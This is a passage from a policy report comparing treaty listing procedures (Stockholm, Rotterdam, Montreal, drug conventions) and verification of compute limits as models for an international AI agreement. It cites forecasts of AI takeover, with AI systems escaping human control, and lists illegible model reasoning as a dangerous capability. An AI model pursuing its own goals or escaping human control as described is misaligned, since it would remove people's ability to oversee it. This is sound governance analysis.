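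The 2025 meeting considered ten chemicals and listed two, both pesticides. Ten years earlier, the parties had accepted that one of these, a strong form of fenthion, met the criteria. Earth Negotiations Bulletin notes that countries using the two pesticides had delayed their listing, whereas nearly all the remaining objections come from producers. That is discouraging for AI, where the countries with the most to lose from a listing would be the producers.

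The pesticide chlorpyrifos allows an unusually direct comparison of the two treaties. On 4 May 2025 the Stockholm parties agreed to eliminate it. Four days later, at the same joint meeting in Geneva, the Rotterdam parties could not agree even to share information about it when it is traded, because Russia objected. Russia could tolerate the ban, probably because a Stockholm listing does not bind Russia until it accepts the listing. Rotterdam listings bind every party on a fixed date. The Rotterdam listing of carbosulfan, the other pesticide listed that week, took effect for all parties in under six months.

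Opponents also say that a Rotterdam listing has effects beyond those in its text. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization treats listed pesticides as highly hazardous, and Argentina complains that private certification bodies treat a listing as a ban, which shuts its farmers out of some markets. Observers at the meeting replied that the main certification bodies had already marked those chemicals as hazardous. If Argentina is right, a procedural duty can restrain trade through private bodies that the treaty does not bind, and governments will resist it much as they would a limit.

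Stockholm had bans from the start, and its committee extended them. Rotterdam began with notices in 1998 and still has only notices, because nothing in it turns a listing into a ban. Neither treaty is therefore a clear example of starting with procedures and adding limits later. An AI agreement whose list led only to reports would, like Rotterdam, have no way to turn a listing into a ban, however good its experts were.

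### Binding everyone by vote

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals has a stronger device, called an adjustment, which lets the parties tighten the timetable for cutting a chemical the protocol already controls. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The new timetable binds every party six months later, including those that voted against it.

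Gehring (2007), in *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*, found that the parties had adopted every adjustment by consensus up to then. The threat of a vote may have helped produce that consensus, but no state had been outvoted, so we don't know whether one would have obeyed. He also found no other environmental treaty that had copied the procedure. He thinks states accepted it because they already knew the chemicals and expected to phase them out, so the political risk was small.

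Adding a new chemical to the protocol is slower, because it takes an amendment that each state must ratify. By November 2004 the protocol had 188 parties. The 1990 amendment was in force for 175 of them, but the 1999 amendment for only 84. The same division would suit an AI agreement in which states had already accepted a cap on training runs. They might let a vote lower the cap but require ratification for any new kind of restriction.

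The UN drug conventions of 1961 and 1971 also allow new items to be added by vote. An expert committee of the World Health Organization assesses a substance, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, votes on whether to place it in one of the conventions' schedules. Under the 1961 convention a simple majority is enough. The decision binds each party once that party receives notice, including the many with no seat on the commission. The process can be quick. Isotonitazene, a powerful synthetic opioid, began to spread in 2019. The experts reviewed it in October 2020, and the commission put it under the strictest controls on production and trade in April 2021. In an emergency the commission can also impose provisional controls while the experts assess the substance.

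Removing a drug is much harder. The 1961 convention placed cannabis in Schedule IV, a category for especially dangerous drugs with little medical value, and the WHO's experts did not fully review it until 2018. They recommended removing it from that schedule. The commission agreed in December 2020, by 27 votes to 25 with one abstention, and left cannabis in Schedule I, where most of the controls apply. The classification had lasted 59 years, although doctors in many countries no longer believed it. Bolivia secured an exception for the coca leaf, which many Bolivians chew, by leaving the convention and rejoining in 2013 with a reservation that permits the practice.

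Listings under these conventions have no expiry date, so a drug stays where it is until someone asks for a review and wins a vote. A government that proposes relaxing controls risks looking soft on drugs, and doing nothing carries no political risk. A government that proposed taking a dangerous AI capability off a list would probably face the same problem.

### The choices a drafter faces

The four procedures differ in these ways:

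| | Stockholm | Rotterdam | Montreal adjustments | 1961 drug convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start | Any party | Usually countries in two regions that have restricted the chemical | Any party | Any party, or the WHO |
| Final decision | Three-quarters vote if consensus fails | Consensus | Two-thirds vote with two separate majorities if consensus fails | Simple majority of the commission |
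| Can a state opt out? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Result | Elimination or restriction | Informed consent to imports | Faster cuts | Controls on production, trade and use |

States usually demand a veto over listings that bind everyone, as they did in the Rotterdam Convention, but they can accept majority decisions if they are allowed to opt out, as they did in the Stockholm Convention. The procedures in the Montreal Protocol and the drug treaties have neither a veto nor an opt-out. States accepted that for ozone because they could foresee the cuts, and for drugs perhaps because most already wanted to ban the substances.

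A treaty can attach consequences to opting out. Under the Stockholm Convention, a party that has not accepted a chemical's listing counts as a non-party for that chemical. Where exports are still legal, other parties may sell it the chemical only if it certifies every year how it will use it and promises to protect people and the environment. Under other treaties, one country's objection affects the rest. Gehring describes how an objection under the whaling convention gives all other members more time to object, so that nobody has to accept a restriction while a competitor avoids it. Under the Baltic Sea convention, a single objection stops a new annex rule for everyone.

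### An imaginary committee for AI

In an example invented for this report, an expert committee keeps two lists of AI capabilities and training methods. States must notify one another about any model that involves an item on the first list, and may not train or release a model that involves an item on the second without agreed safeguards. A listed capability might be guiding an untrained person through producing a dangerous virus, and a listed method might be training a model to reason in a form that people cannot read.

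A government whose own laboratory is the first to discover a dangerous capability has a reason to keep quiet about it, and every government has a reason to nominate its rival's strongest capabilities for review. The committee should therefore be able to start a review itself, as the WHO can with drugs, using results from the national safety institutes.

The Stockholm Convention's screening relies on properties that chemists can measure, such as whether a chemical's half-life in water exceeds two months. AI testers have no equally settled measures, and a model that shows no dangerous capability in one test may show it when prompted more skilfully. An AI committee would have to act on findings that harm is likely, as Stockholm's does, and accept that some will be wrong. It would also have to keep some evidence secret. The convention forbids treating health and safety information as confidential,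 but publishing exactly how a model helps to make a virus would be dangerous.

A committee could list either banned training methods or banned capabilities. If it lists methods, developers could switch to close variants, as companies do with banned chemicals. The parties to the Stockholm Convention listed one group of fluorinated chemicals in 2009, a second in 2019, a third in 2022 and a fourth in 2025, when they were already arguing about how to stop users from switching to another. AI developers could vary a training method far more cheaply than a factory can change its chemistry. Listing capabilities would avoid this problem, because the ban would apply however a model acquired them. But inspectors could check for a listed method by reading code, while a capability might only show up once the model existed.

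The United States and China would probably both stay out if other countries could outvote either of them. Requiring both to agree, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, would give each a veto. As a compromise, the committee could list something provisionally for six months by a two-thirds vote while the two governments decided whether to make the listing permanent. Other states could deny advanced chips to a state that opted out, on the model of Stockholm's certificates. That threat would be stronger against a country that imports its chips than against one that designs or makes them.

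Every listing would lapse after three years unless the parties renewed it, so nobody would have to campaign for its removal. But one state could then end a sound restriction by refusing to renew it. A committee report before each renewal would at least make that refusal awkward.

The timetable for this committee, beside the one for UV-328, might look like this:

| Step | UV-328 | Imaginary AI committee |
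|---|---|---|
| Nomination to the end of screening | 8 months | 2 weeks |
| Screening to recommendation | 20 months | 10 weeks |
| Recommendation to decision by the parties | 8 months | 1 month |
| Decision to legal effect | 21 months | 1 month |
| Total | 57 months | About 5 months |

The Stockholm Convention's process would be far too slow for AI. OpenAI published GPT-3 in the month when Switzerland nominated UV-328, and released GPT-4.5 a day after the ban took effect. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first models trained to reason at length all came out between those dates. Under the drug conventions, controls can follow expert review in five or six months, though drugs are much easier to define than AI systems.

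Even five months is longer than the time between many releases now, since leading developers bring out new models several times a year. The committee would not have to keep up with every release, though, because once it listed a capability, the listing would cover every later model that had it. The danger is in the gap between a capability's first appearance and the date its listing takes effect. If a developer published a model's files during those months, no listing could recall them. Provisional controls after screening would shorten the gap to about two weeks. To close it, the committee would have to list capabilities based on forecasts, before any model had them. Similarly, the Stockholm Convention requires countries that already screen new chemicals to try to keep out any with the characteristics of a persistent pollutant, even if they are not listed.

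### Rules that states never ratified

Many governments would object that such a committee could bind them to rules their parliaments had never approved. The usual legal answer is that a state consents if it could have opted out but stayed silent. Gehring is sceptical because he thinks this reading does more to preserve the principle of consent than to describe what happens when a collective decision binds states that did nothing. He also observed that newer environmental treaties had mostly reserved quick amendment for truly technical details. The Stockholm Convention is an important exception, since its annexes contain the bans themselves.

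States ratified both the procedure and its boundaries. Parties to the Stockholm Convention approved the screening criteria along with the treaty. They can change those criteria only by consensus, although they can add a chemical without it. A party can also leave on a year's notice after three years as a member. Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol have tighter boundaries, because they can only change the timetable for chemicals that states have already agreed to control.

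This answer is weaker for AI. A government that joined the Stockholm Convention could guess roughly which of its industries might suffer, but one that accepted an open-ended list of dangerous AI capabilities could not know whether the list would one day include its largest companies' main product. Narrow criteria in the treaty text would help, for example by limiting the list to weapons of mass destruction and escape from human control. But they would also exclude any danger the drafters had not foreseen, and a flexible list is attractive because it can cover such dangers.

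National courts may also refuse to enforce these decisions. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled on a decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol about how much of the pesticide methyl bromide the United States could exempt from a ban. The court held that such decisions were political commitments that American courts could not enforce, partly because treating them as law would raise doubts about handing lawmaking power to an international body. Congress could solve the problem by writing an AI list into American law, but it would probably want to approve each addition, as China already does under the Stockholm Convention.

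## Whether starting with procedure delays binding limits

The Rotterdam Convention, in force since 2004, requires notices about dangerous chemicals, and nothing in it leads from a notice to a ban. The deferral objection is the fear that an AI agreement built from reports and assessments would get stuck in the same way. It has four premises:

1. AI systems dangerous enough to need limits may arrive within a few years.
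2. States need longer than that to get from a procedural agreement to binding limits.
3. A procedural agreement relieves the pressure for limits, because governments can point to it as proof that they have acted.
4. Some of the harm would be permanent, so later limits could not make up for it.

The claim about pressure matters most for choosing between the two approaches. If a procedural agreement does not delay binding limits, someone who wants those limits can support it and keep campaigning for them.

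Scher and colleagues accept nearly all of the objection. Villalobos and Maas share much of the worry but still recommend a framework convention, provided it contains some firm obligations from the start. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would put a limit before any treaty. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

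### How soon dangerous systems might arrive

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined OpenAI's board. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), anyone who tried to stop them would have as little chance as a private citizen trying to stop the American military.

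In an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and well above 10 per cent if developers went ahead at full speed. He gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year if nobody slowed down.

Lifland and colleagues reached similar dates using a report by METR, which measures what AI models can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused most of the increase. The forecasters now expect "superhuman AI researchers" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume no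 deliberate slowdown.

These dates are unstable. Less than three months earlier, the group member who expected the fastest progress had given only an even chance of superhuman AI researchers before 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved another milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A forecast that can move by a year in one season is a poor basis for a treaty's timetable. But recent errors have mostly been underestimates of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and that forecasters with the best records in geopolitics had done even worse.

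In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the METR report is evidence about AI research and very little else, because an AI that is excellent at improving AI might still lack the data to master other work. He also thinks extra computing power for experiments explains much of Anthropic's progress. He points out that Google DeepMind has caught up with its rivals in public models, which would be odd if the company with the best internal AI were extending its lead.

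The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every task that anyone can specify. He thinks people will keep the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks. He and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

A reader can accept the alarming direction of AI development and doubt its speed, a distinction Williams (2026) draws in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. The deferral objection depends on speed, but not on dangerous systems arriving by 2027. Even if Tadepalli is right about 2027, such systems could arrive in 2032, which would be soon enough to overtake most of the treaties below.

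### How long earlier treaties took

The table counts from the date when states adopted the first agreement.

| Subject | First agreement | Next step | Time to adoption | Time to legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | 1979 convention | 1985 protocol cutting sulphur by 30 per cent | 5½ years | 8 years |
| Ozone | 1985 convention | 1987 Montreal Protocol | 2½ years | 4 years |
| Climate | 1992 convention | 1997 Kyoto Protocol | 5½ years | 13 years |
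| Tobacco | 2003 convention | 2012 protocol against smuggling | 9½ years | 15 years |
| Biological weapons | 1986 reporting forms | Protocol on declarations and inspections | Talks collapsed after 15 years | Never |
| Pandemics | 2025 agreement | Annex on sharing pathogens and vaccines | Unfinished after 18 months | Not in force |

Only the air pollution, ozone and climate cases show states moving from general duties to numerical limits. The tobacco convention already contained a substantive rule, that health warnings must cover at least 30 per cent of a cigarette packet, and its protocol deals mainly with licences and tracking. Villalobos and Maas add two biodiversity protocols, which took effect ten and 21 years after their parent convention.

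If states signed a procedural AI agreement in 2027 and then moved as quickly as they did on ozone, limits would take effect in about 2031. At the pace of the climate treaties, they would take effect in 2040. Even the earlier date is beyond the three years in Christiano's warning.

But the first agreement takes time too. Governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate on pandemics and reached agreement in May 2025. The Nordic countries began raising cross-border air pollution in the 1960s and, according to Gehring, took it from one international organisation to another for about a decade before the 1979 convention. If the forecasts for 2027 are right, a treaty of limits negotiated at a normal pace would also come too late, so the order in which states agree things would hardly matter. The order also matters little if the danger is forty years away. The objection is strongest for dangers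 that arrive between about 2030 and 2040, when limits might be in force only if states had agreed them first.

### Why ozone was fast and climate slow

The negotiators of the 1985 ozone convention wanted a limit but could not agree on one. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries favoured restricting aerosol sprays, as some of them had already done at home. The European Community preferred a ceiling on production that its factories had not yet reached. The conference therefore adopted a convention on research and cooperation, and a resolution calling for talks on a protocol. The resolution asked for the protocol to be ready in 1987 if possible, and the negotiators met that date.

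Several things helped. Two months after the convention, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which alarmed the public before anyone had proved the cause. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, publicly backed international limits in 1986. Substitutes looked feasible, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. The negotiators also did not wait for everyone. Gehring counts 58 states and the European Community at the final conference. Only 25 of those states and the Community signed at once, but they included most of the major polluters.

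Climate negotiators faced a much harder problem, because nearly every part of the economy burned fossil fuels and no cheap replacement was available. European governments wanted binding targets in the 1992 convention, but the United States refused. In 1995 the parties set a deadline of 1997 for a stronger agreement, and they met it in Kyoto. Ratification caused the longest delay. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that spared developing countries from new limits, and in 2001 George W. Bush rejected the protocol. It could take effect only once the countries ratifying it accounted for 55 per cent of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, so the others had to wait for Russia, which ratified it in late 2004.

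AI has features of both CFCs and coal. A few companies in a few countries train the most capable models, as a few companies once made CFCs. But those models are useful in almost every industry, and no safer substitute offers the same benefits. They also have far greater military use than refrigerants or coal did. A small group of states could probably write an AI protocol quickly, but it is more doubtful that they would ratify it.

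### What these intervals cannot show

Climate limits may have come late because states began with a framework convention, or states may have chosen the convention because they could not agree on limits. The history fits both explanations equally well. Villalobos and Maas cite the lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, who sees the need for a framework convention as a sign of political stalemate. If she is right, framework conventions are mostly used in the hard cases, and comparing them with treaties that began with limits would be unfair.

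No one can know what would have happened if negotiators had demanded binding caps in the 1992 climate talks. Governments might have accepted modest caps five years earlier than they did, or the talks might have broken down and left no convention, no emissions reports and no yearly meetings.

Trying to agree on limits first can fail for years, as it did with nuclear weapons. In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should control all dangerous nuclear work, with no veto for states that broke the rules. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first, and by the end of the year the plan had effectively failed. The two countries agreed on their first binding limit on nuclear weapons, a partial test ban, in 1963, when they had roughly 30,000 warheads between them. Starting with reports might not have worked better, because Stalin's government was unlikely to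 report honestly on its bomb programme.

### The failed biological weapons protocol

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention started with a ban and added the weak reporting forms in 1986. In 1991 they asked a group of experts whether verification was feasible, and from 1995 they negotiated a protocol with stronger procedures. By spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have made states declare their biodefence work and certain laboratories, accept visits to declared sites, and allow investigations of suspected breaches.

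In July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol. Its delegate said it would not catch cheats and would put defence work and commercial secrets at risk. In September *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had been doing secret biodefence research, including building a model of a Soviet germ bomb, which the government might have had to declare under the protocol. On the last day of a review conference that December, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year.

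The reporting forms do not seem to have caused this failure. Just five years after agreeing on the forms, states expanded them and began studying verification. The talks failed because the most powerful party did not believe that inspectors could tell permitted work from forbidden work without imposing too great a burden. The R Street Institute makes nearly the same argument about AI. A draft AI treaty with limits would face this objection at the first meeting, whereas a procedural agreement might postpone it for years.

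Later events support the deferral objection better. When the conference resumed in 2002, the parties agreed to hold annual meetings on subjects such as national laws and laboratory security. The meetings took up diplomats' time, but nobody had a mandate to negotiate inspections. Twenty-five years after the collapse, the parties still have no verification protocol.

### Do weak agreements displace stronger ones?

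Forests are perhaps the clearest case of a weak institution taking the place of a treaty. Governments failed to agree on a forest convention at the Rio summit in 1992. In 2000 they created the United Nations Forum on Forests, which discusses policy but cannot adopt binding rules. They considered a treaty again in 2015 and decided to continue without one. Villalobos and Maas cite the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov, who calls such bodies "empty institutions" and argues that governments may set them up to hide a failed negotiation and to quieten demands for real policy.

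On climate, Villalobos and Maas cite a review by Isak Stoddard and colleagues that suggests the 1992 convention's vague obligations helped cause the delay in cutting emissions. That is plausible, but Matz-Lück's stalemate may also explain the delay, since a government that wanted to avoid binding cuts in 1992 would have wanted to avoid them without the convention too.

The air pollution treaties are the best evidence that weak agreements can prepare the way for strong ones. The parties paid for a network of monitoring stations, and scientists used the results to estimate how much of each country's sulphur fell on the others. The second sulphur protocol, in 1994, used that work to set a different target for each country, based on how much acid the affected soils and lakes could absorb. But states had already adopted a limit without this evidence. The 1985 protocol required the same 30 per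 cent cut from every party, which was crude but started the cuts nine years earlier. West Germany had also dropped its opposition to limits in 1982, after reports that its forests were dying, and monitoring data alone might not have persuaded it.

Military notifications in Europe followed a similar course. The 1975 duty to announce manoeuvres led to stricter notification rules and inspections in 1986, and in 1990 NATO and the Warsaw Pact agreed to limit their tanks, artillery and aircraft. The officials who negotiated those limits already had some experience of inspecting one another's forces. Mikhail Gorbachev's wish to cut the Soviet army also helped them.

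These histories suggest that procedures seldom produce limits unless a powerful government already wants them, and that a weak forum can last for decades when none does. They do not show that procedures usually displace limits. Extra caution is warranted for an AI agreement because some advocates of talks, including the R Street Institute, oppose binding constraints on principle and would be satisfied if the process never moved past its first stage.

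### Harm that later limits could not repair

Some delay in protecting the ozone layer was tolerable because the damage built up gradually and the layer can heal. Scientists expect it to return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040. A cap that came four years late therefore still worked, though the delay meant more skin cancer and a slower recovery.

A late limit on AI might achieve nothing if the worst forecasts are right, because people could not impose it on systems they no longer controlled. Theft could also be permanent, since a company cannot get a stolen method back by agreeing to a treaty afterwards. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, because he expects China to steal them otherwise.

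Most harm from AI is less permanent than this. A government can correct a biased benefits system or compensate fraud victims, and a few years' delay in regulating such problems, though harmful, does no permanent damage. Limits can also do permanent damage, because relaxing a cap later does not help a patient who died waiting for an AI-designed drug. The premise is therefore strong for loss of control of AI and the spread of dangerous capabilities, but weak for much else. That suggests putting limits on those few dangers first and leaving the rest to procedures.

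### If no one will sign a limit

Supporters of procedures reply that limits were not achievable in the cases critics cite. The ozone negotiators tried for a limit in 1985, as did the Europeans in 1992, and each time the alternative to a weak convention was probably no convention at all. Scher and colleagues themselves say that no government is ready to sign their draft. Villalobos and Maas also cite the lawyer Timothy Meyer's argument that a standing treaty body makes it harder for a state to choose its negotiating partners issue by issue, so a country that joins early can count on a seat at later talks.

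The reply that states would not have accepted a limit anyway is a good one when someone has tested it. Governments often find out what others will accept only by negotiating, and Washington and Beijing may each be willing to accept a limit in return for some concession that outsiders have not thought of. A negotiator who opens by asking only for reports will never learn whether a narrow limit was possible. Negotiators lose little by asking for the limit first and settling for reports if it is refused.

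Supporters also reply that reporting builds the institutions that limits need. An inspector cannot enforce a cap on training runs without a list of data centres, trained staff and a common way to count computation. If states set these up in the first year, they could put a later limit into effect much sooner after adopting it. This helps only if the reports cover what is needed to enforce the limit. States have submitted information under the Biological Weapons Convention for forty years, but this has not led to the creation of an international inspectorate.

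### Deadlines and expiry dates

A treaty can include a deadline meant to force the next step. The ozone and climate negotiators met their deadlines for adopting a protocol, but the pandemic negotiators missed theirs. The WHO reports that its governing body, the World Health Assembly, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The agreement left one of the hardest subjects to an annex, which will set the terms on which countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and receive vaccines and medicines in return.

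Governments were supposed to finish the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement by May 2026. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that they gave themselves another year, and that African countries and the European Union proposed rival models in July. A central dispute is whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts with manufacturers or only minimum terms. After the September session, Ramakrishnan (2026) wrote in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. In November the governments again promised to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

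To prevent deferral, the drafters barred states from signing the main agreement until the annex is ready, so no government can ratify the easier main agreement and ignore the harder annex. But this rule has not sped up work on the annex, and meanwhile the main agreement is not in force either.

An expiry date puts pressure on the states that value the existing agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years. When that term ended in 1995, the nuclear powers wanted to make the treaty permanent, and other members used the occasion to obtain promises, including one to complete a full ban on nuclear tests by 1996. The United Nations adopted the ban on time, but it has still not taken effect because 44 named countries must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not.

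An AI agreement could likewise expire after three years unless its parties had added a limit. The deadline would push the leading AI powers to agree on one if they depended on each other's reports. If they found the reports a nuisance, they would let the agreement lapse and have neither reports nor limits.

### A trigger clause, step by step

A trigger clause puts the limit in the original agreement, so states do not need to negotiate it later. It also suits people who disagree about timing. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research soon. Narayanan doubts that a runaway process will follow, but he considers fully autonomous self-improvement a better target for regulation than compute thresholds. Both could accept a limit that applies only when AI is doing most of the work of improving AI. If the sceptics are right, the clause will never stop anything, and the only expense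 will be the tests.

Suppose two governments agree to this invented clause: "If AI systems make any developer's research staff five times as productive, then from the thirtieth day neither party shall permit a training run above 10^25 FLOP until both have agreed on safeguards."

First, someone has to measure productivity, and Tadepalli's figures show how much the result can depend on the method. In informal polls at Anthropic, reported gains reached twelvefold in October 2026. OpenAI instead asked its researchers how much computing power or how many colleagues they would give up to keep the latest AI, and Tadepalli calculates that their answers imply a gain of about 1.3 times. The surveys covered different companies, so some of the gap may be real. But he doubts that Anthropic's gain is even sevenfold, because he calculates that the company would then rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers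 than its best models. The clause would already have stopped large training runs if gains were measured by Anthropic's polls, but would be far from doing so if they were measured by OpenAI's method.

The drafters could specify a test, such as timing researchers on similar projects with and without AI. The developer would then choose the projects, unless outsiders did, and it would know that a high score could close down its most valuable work. Its government might want the result kept secret. So the clause also needs someone to rule that the condition has been met, and each candidate gives a leading state a way out:

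| Who decides | How a leading state could avoid the pause |
|---|---|
| Its own safety institute | Order more tests |
| Both governments together | Refuse to agree |
| An independent panel, by majority | Withhold the data, or block appointments to the panel |
| Nobody, because the score applies automatically | Arrange the work so that the score stays below five |

Changing what happens in a deadlock can help. After the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a United Nations resolution let any participant complain of a serious breach. The old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member's veto of that vote would restore the sanctions instead of preventing them. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

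Even this clause led to a dispute over who could invoke it. The United States tried in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and nearly all the other council members replied that it was no longer a participant. In 2025 Russia and China refused to recognise the returning sanctions. The procedure also restrained a weaker country that had no vote in the council, whereas an AI clause would have to restrain the powers that wrote it.

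An AI version could stop large training runs 30 days after either government complained, unless an independent panel found that the condition had not been met. The country that was behind would be tempted to complain constantly. The drafters could discourage this by making both countries pause, or by allowing only one complaint a year, although a pause would still set the leader back more. Two governments are more likely to accept such terms while neither knows which of them will be ahead when the clause applies. Once one country's models approach the threshold, its government will know that the clause mainly restrains it.

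## Technical work on verifying reports and limits

Critics such as the R Street Institute object that inspectors could not verify compliance with limits on AI. This is a reason to prefer procedural duties only if inspectors could verify compliance with those duties more easily.

Inspectors can check three things about a report: whether the state filed it, whether it is correct, and whether it is complete. Filing is easy to check against a deadline. To check correctness, inspectors compare the report with what it describes, such as the chips and records in a data centre. Completeness is much harder to check, because inspectors have to look for activity that the state did not declare, in places it may not have mentioned.

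Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that checking a state's declarations can miss undeclared activities. Until 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked the nuclear material that states had declared. Iraq's declarations seemed to be in order, but it was also running a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access so that they can also look for undeclared activities.

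### A duty and a ban at the same threshold

Compare a duty to report every training run above 10^25 FLOP with a ban on such runs. An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, roughly 40 per cent of its rated speed. A run at the threshold therefore takes

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds,

or about 7 million chip-hours. That is 10,000 chips working for 29 days.

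To enforce either rule, inspectors must know where large groups of chips are, whether those chips are training a model or running an existing one, and how long they have worked on the same model. Inspectors would also need to know how efficiently the developer had used the chips, because they could not tell from chip-hours alone which side of the threshold a run was on. The estimates in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues imply about 10^15 operations per second from the same chip, and at that rate 7 million chip-hours would amount to 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

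Suppose inspectors discover 10,000 chips that have been running at full power for a month. Under either rule, they must establish whether the chips were training a single model. If so, the state has breached the ban. To find a breach of the duty to report, inspectors must also check whether the run is on the state's list, which is easy.

States have less reason to hide a run they only have to report, because the run is legal. Most would probably declare their commercial data centres, so inspectors could concentrate on the rest. A government might still conceal a military project, or a run that showed how far ahead it was. Under a ban, declaring a forbidden run would mean admitting a violation, so a state determined to carry one out would have to hide it.

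A missed training run also matters more under a ban. If inspectors miss one run in twenty under a reporting duty, other governments still have a list that is 95 per cent complete, which is good enough for many purposes. Under a ban, one missed run may give the cheating state a lead over rivals that held back because they trusted the agreement. A reporting duty can therefore be worth having with weaker verification, but only because it is meant to achieve less. The model produced by a missed run would be just as dangerous under either rule.

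Reporting duties also tend to have lower thresholds than bans, since reporting a training run is less of a burden than giving it up, and this can make them harder to verify. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires states to report runs above 10^22 FLOP, which ten chips could complete in a month at the slower rate. Finding every undeclared run of that size would be far harder than finding every run above 10^25 FLOP.

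### Finding undeclared chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, collected the verification measures from eight proposals for international AI agreements. They left out proposals that dealt only with institutions or described a single measure. They sorted the measures by purpose: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. Then they asked whether each task would still be feasible if a dangerous model needed fewer chips. (Barten also helped write the proposal for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulties.)

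They are fairly confident that new chips can be tracked, because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies make the high-speed memory. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a small number of sites.

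They are also confident about chips already under monitoring. Inspectors would have access to the building, cameras and meters would record activity, and officials could rerun part of a declared job to see whether it gave the same result. If doubts remained, the inspectors could have the power cut off.

An inspector who cannot tell what a data centre is doing can switch it off as a last resort only if the agreement contains a limit. A pure reporting duty gives no grounds for this, because it does not forbid any use of the data centre. In this respect, correctness may be easier to enforce under a ban.

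Undeclared chips are where Koopmanschap and Barten expect verification to fail first. The table combines their findings with the slower training rate used above.

| H100 chips at one site | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | What an observer could see from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 days | 7 hours | A very large site that is difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 3 days | Distinctive cooling equipment, unless someone has hidden it |
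| 1,000 | 9½ months | 29 days | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's |
| 100 | 8 years | 9½ months | Nothing distinctive |

The figure of 10,000 chips comes from one analysis of satellite images. Its software recognised every data centre in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four that used less. Intelligence agencies may do better, and they can combine images with informants, sales records and electricity bills. But even at 10,000 to 100,000 chips, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state making a serious effort could hide a site. That range includes the run in the worked example, so states could not currently be certain that nothing was missing under either a duty or a ban at 10^25 FLOP.

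Sales and ownership records narrow the search. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Those chips are probably scattered among many owners, but working together they could reach 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours.

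The problem gets worse as training methods improve. If the computation needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, the rate mentioned earlier, a model that takes 10,000 chips running for a month today would take about 1,100 two years later. A site that small would be much harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. An agreement would have to lower its threshold to keep covering equally dangerous models, and each reduction would make it harder to check that reports were complete.

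This is a good reason to start registering new chips early, whatever one thinks about early limits. If every new chip goes straight into a reliable register, inspectors only have to search for those that existed before the agreement began.

Koopmanschap and Barten examined only whether these measures were technically feasible. They did not address how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules honestly at home, or what should happen after inspectors found a violation. Either problem could cause an agreement to fail before the size of data centres became an obstacle.

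### Which hardware measures are ready

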